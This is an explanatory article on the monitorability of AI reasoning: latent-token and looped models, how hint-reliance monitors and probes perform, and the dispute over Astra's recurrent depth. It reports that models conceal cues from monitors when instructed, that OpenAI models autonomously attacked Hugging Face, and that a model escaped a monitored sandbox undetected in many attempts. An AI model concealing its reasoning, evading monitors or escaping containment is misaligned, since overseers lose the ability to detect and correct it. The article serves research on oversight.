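Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how well monitors detect this kind of copying. They compared models that reason in writing, models that reason in latent tokens and models that answer directly. Each model answered every question twice, once as written and once with a hint in which the user suggests the correct answer. An answer counts as hint-reliant only if the hint changed it and the new answer matches the hint. For a question whose correct answer is 18, the labels work like this:

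| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Hint-reliant? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18 | Yes |
| 18 | 18 | No |
| 14 | 14 | No |
| 14 | 15 | No |

The monitor receives only the run with the hint. If the hints were wrong, the monitor could simply check whether the answer matched the hint, because the model would rarely give the same wrong answer without the hint. With correct hints, a match might also mean that the model solved the problem on its own.

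All the models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B. For arithmetic, Ferreira and colleagues used the published CODI and SIM-CoT models, whose latent tokens were weakly and strongly supervised, respectively. For commonsense questions, they trained their own models on ECQA, a multiple-choice dataset with explanations written by people. The published arithmetic models didn't exploit the hints, and CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when it received the correct answer as a hint. So they fine-tuned every model to rely on hints, which raised CODI's accuracy with hints to 94.5% and left its accuracy without them almost unchanged, at 54.4%. They saved checkpoints throughout this training to cover a range from weak to strong reliance.

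They compared several kinds of monitor:

- A simple rule flags every answer that matches the hint.
- A text classifier, which is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, reads the hinted question and the answer. Some versions also read the written reasoning, the top ten tokens from vocabulary projection at each latent position, or the text from SIM-CoT's decoder.
- A prompted monitor, Qwen3-14B, reads the written reasoning with instructions but no special training.
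- A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's activations (its internal vectors) at the answer.

The score is AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random hint-reliant case above a random case that isn't hint-reliant. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

The simple rule does badly when a model relies heavily on hints. If the hint never stops CODI from solving a problem it could otherwise solve, the rule flags all of the hint-reliant cases, which make up 40.1% of the total, but also 91% of the others. Its AUROC is only 0.55.

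### What the decoded text adds

The table shows average scores for the other monitors. Ferreira and colleagues trained them on GSM8K or ECQA problems, then also tested them on SVAMP word problems and on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. The GSM8K and ECQA scores are the SVAMP and SIQA scores minus the reported changes, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Model | Monitor | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
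|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Question and answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Classifier with the reasoning | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Prompted monitor | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Question and answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
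| CODI | Classifier with projections | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Question and answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Classifier with projections | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Classifier with decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On GSM8K, adding the projections raises the score for both latent models from 0.81 to 0.89, near the 0.92 for written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that projections close the gap.

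SIM-CoT's decoder hardly helps with monitoring, even though training ties each latent token to a written step. In one arithmetic problem, the answer is 600 − 198 − 209 = 193, but the decoded text begins with "1980-198=1710", which is irrelevant and wrong. On commonsense questions, the decoder repeats a stock phrase. For a question about where the US keeps its strategic gold reserve, it repeatedly wrote "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". The projections were no better on commonsense questions. CODI's most common tokens on ECQA were words such as "typically" and "especially".

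Probes on the answer's activations usually perform best. On GSM8K they score highest or within 0.01 of the highest for every model, and on ECQA they lead clearly for every model except SIM-CoT. Hint use can therefore usually be detected from the model's internal state, whether or not its reasoning shows it.

Monitors given only the question and the answer also score surprisingly high, reaching 0.87 on GSM8K for the model without reasoning. They can probably estimate how hard a question is, and a correct answer to a question that is too hard for the model suggests that the model used the hint. The fair measure of decoded text is therefore how much it improves on this monitor's score. Projections add 0.08 on GSM8K and nothing on ECQA.

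Another comparison gave the monitors only the reasoning. For the latent models on arithmetic, a probe on the latent tokens did better than a classifier reading their projections, so the vectors contained useful information that the projected words did not. For written reasoning, the text classifier mostly did better than the probe.

### Contradictions between reasoning and answer

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how often a hint leaves a visible contradiction. In arithmetic, they counted a contradiction when the answer differed from the result of the last written step. In one case, the model wrote 20 − 4 = 16 and 16/20 × 100 = 80, then answered 60. Contradictions appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others.

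For commonsense questions, the reasoning omitted the chosen option in only 26% of hint-reliant cases, compared with 7% of the others. In one such case, the model wrote that people usually use a comforter in the bedroom, then chose "living room". A model can often find a plausible reason for any of several everyday answers, whereas a calculation leads to one number.

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the reasoning and the answer disagree, and 200 of 1,000 answers are hint-reliant:

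| Task | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 158 | 32 | 83% |
| Commonsense | 52 | 56 | 48% |

This alarm alone would have an AUROC of about 0.88 on arithmetic questions and 0.60 on commonsense questions. The trained classifiers that read written reasoning scored 0.92 and 0.68, so contradictions could account for much of what they detect.

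To test the explanation, Ferreira and colleagues created contradictions in commonsense cases where the model relied on a hint, by replacing the written reasoning with reasoning from a different question chosen at random. The classifier's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. This confirms that the classifier responds to mismatches, although reasoning about an unrelated question is much easier to spot than a subtle contradiction. Projections may help in arithmetic for the same reason, if they show a number that disagrees with the answer.

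### New questions and other behaviours

The benefit of projections mostly disappeared on new arithmetic problems. On SVAMP, they improved on the question and answer alone by only 0.02 for CODI and 0.01 for SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT's most common projected tokens were mainly digits and symbols on GSM8K, but on SVAMP the top three were "answer", "Answer" and "answers". Monitoring as a whole transferred fairly well, since every monitor still beat the simple rule.

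Transfer to SIQA was much worse for the latent models. CODI's probe fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and SIM-CoT's fell from 0.78 to 0.53, below the simple rule's 0.63. A probe that works well on familiar questions can therefore fail on new ones, and its output contains no text to show a person why.

The experiment covers one small model and one behaviour, which the researchers deliberately induced. None of the models went through reinforcement learning after they learned to reason in latent tokens. Earlier deletion tests on similar tasks suggest that the commonsense models may also have relied little on their latent tokens. Optimising a model against a monitor can make the monitor's signal unreliable, whether it reads text or activations.

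Probes and trained classifiers also need labelled examples. Labels were easy to get here because the researchers could remove the hint and run the model again. A developer who wants to detect sabotage usually has no such simple comparison. The prompted monitor needed no labels and still scored 0.88 on GSM8K, but Ferreira and colleagues used it only on written reasoning, so their results don't show that a general-purpose monitor, or a person, could interpret the decoded latent tokens without training on labelled examples.

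Ferreira and colleagues cite related evidence from Ramjee, who studied a deliberately planted behaviour in a Coconut-style model. A probe on the model's latent tokens detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked normal.

### Written reasoning as the baseline

Written reasoning can also omit what drove an answer. On ECQA, a classifier that read the written reasoning scored 0.68, while one given only the question and CODI's answer scored 0.78. The models relied on hints to different degrees, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that having text to read doesn't guarantee good monitoring.

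OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The chain of thought also helps investigators after an incident, when they may not know what to look for. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened.

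### Astra and looped layers

The main public dispute about hidden reasoning in a deployed model concerns OpenAI's Astra. On 1 September 2026, before its release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that it used a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer passes each token's vector through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some or all of the layers several times before it predicts the next token:

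effective depth = layers used once + number of loops × layers in the loop

Looping is a different design from decodable latent tokens:

| | Latent tokens | Looped layers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the extra computation happens | In new positions, one after another | Within a single position |
| What happens to the written reasoning | Vectors replace some or all of it | The model still writes it one token at a time |
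| What a decoder could try to reproduce | The step that a vector replaces | No particular text, since no written step is missing |

Both designs let a model do more computation between written words, which weakens the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report by writing that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model with that depth would still have to write down much of its reasoning. Latent tokens can hide far more reasoning, because a stretch of 50, as in LaTER, makes the computation between written words about 50 times as deep.

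*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay published the day after the report, collects several arguments from critics who were not satisfied. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the number of loops could be an adjustable setting that OpenAI had kept low but could easily raise. He asked whether the model would perform better with more loops, and whether it was already unusually good at reasoning without text. Geoffrey Irving argued that limiting depth helps only if the limit is very low. Others told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

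Even doubling a model's depth may matter. The essay cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning. If that held for repeated layers, doubling the depth would make those tasks about six times as long. According to the essay, the estimate is uncertain, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that loop counts will keep growing. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training, while the larger and more recent Loopie uses only two.

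Better disclosure would settle part of the dispute. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting it into words, and asks companies to share such information. Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki himself, called for monitorability reports in an earlier paper. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the EU's code of practice, companies file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

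### Testing looped models directly

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) tested whether looping makes written reasoning less informative. The study ran Ouro, an open family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, with four, six and eight loops. Four is the usual setting and gives the larger model's 48 layers an effective depth of 192.

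The models received a cue, such as the user's guess at the answer, and a monitor checked the written reasoning for an acknowledgment that the model had used it. The score divides the share of successful answers that the monitor flags by the smallest share that the cue must have caused. For example, if a model succeeds 80% of the time with the cue and 40% without it, the cue accounts for at least half of the successes. A monitor that flags 30% of the successes scores 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

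Some tests also told the model to conceal the cue. Under that instruction, the smaller model's scores fell on three of the eight tasks:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable. Changes in accuracy did not explain the drops in score. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that looped models were systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is less reliable because the models also differ in their training data and methods. The results suggest that extra loops can make concealment easier on some tasks, but the models tested were far smaller than Astra.

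### Later statements and tests

On 6 September, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) set out his views on monitoring in *An Alien Mind*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as saying that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". It adds that, according to Astra's system card, monitoring works substantially less well for Astra than for Sol, another OpenAI model. Astra is much better at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes.

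Architecture is only part of the cause. In its November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The study also found a link between better base models and reasoning without writing it down, and draganover (2026) collects more evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. That post, dated 5 December, still describes Astra as "reportedly" looped.

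The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news summary, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from looping, since Astra is also a more capable model overall.

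Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.
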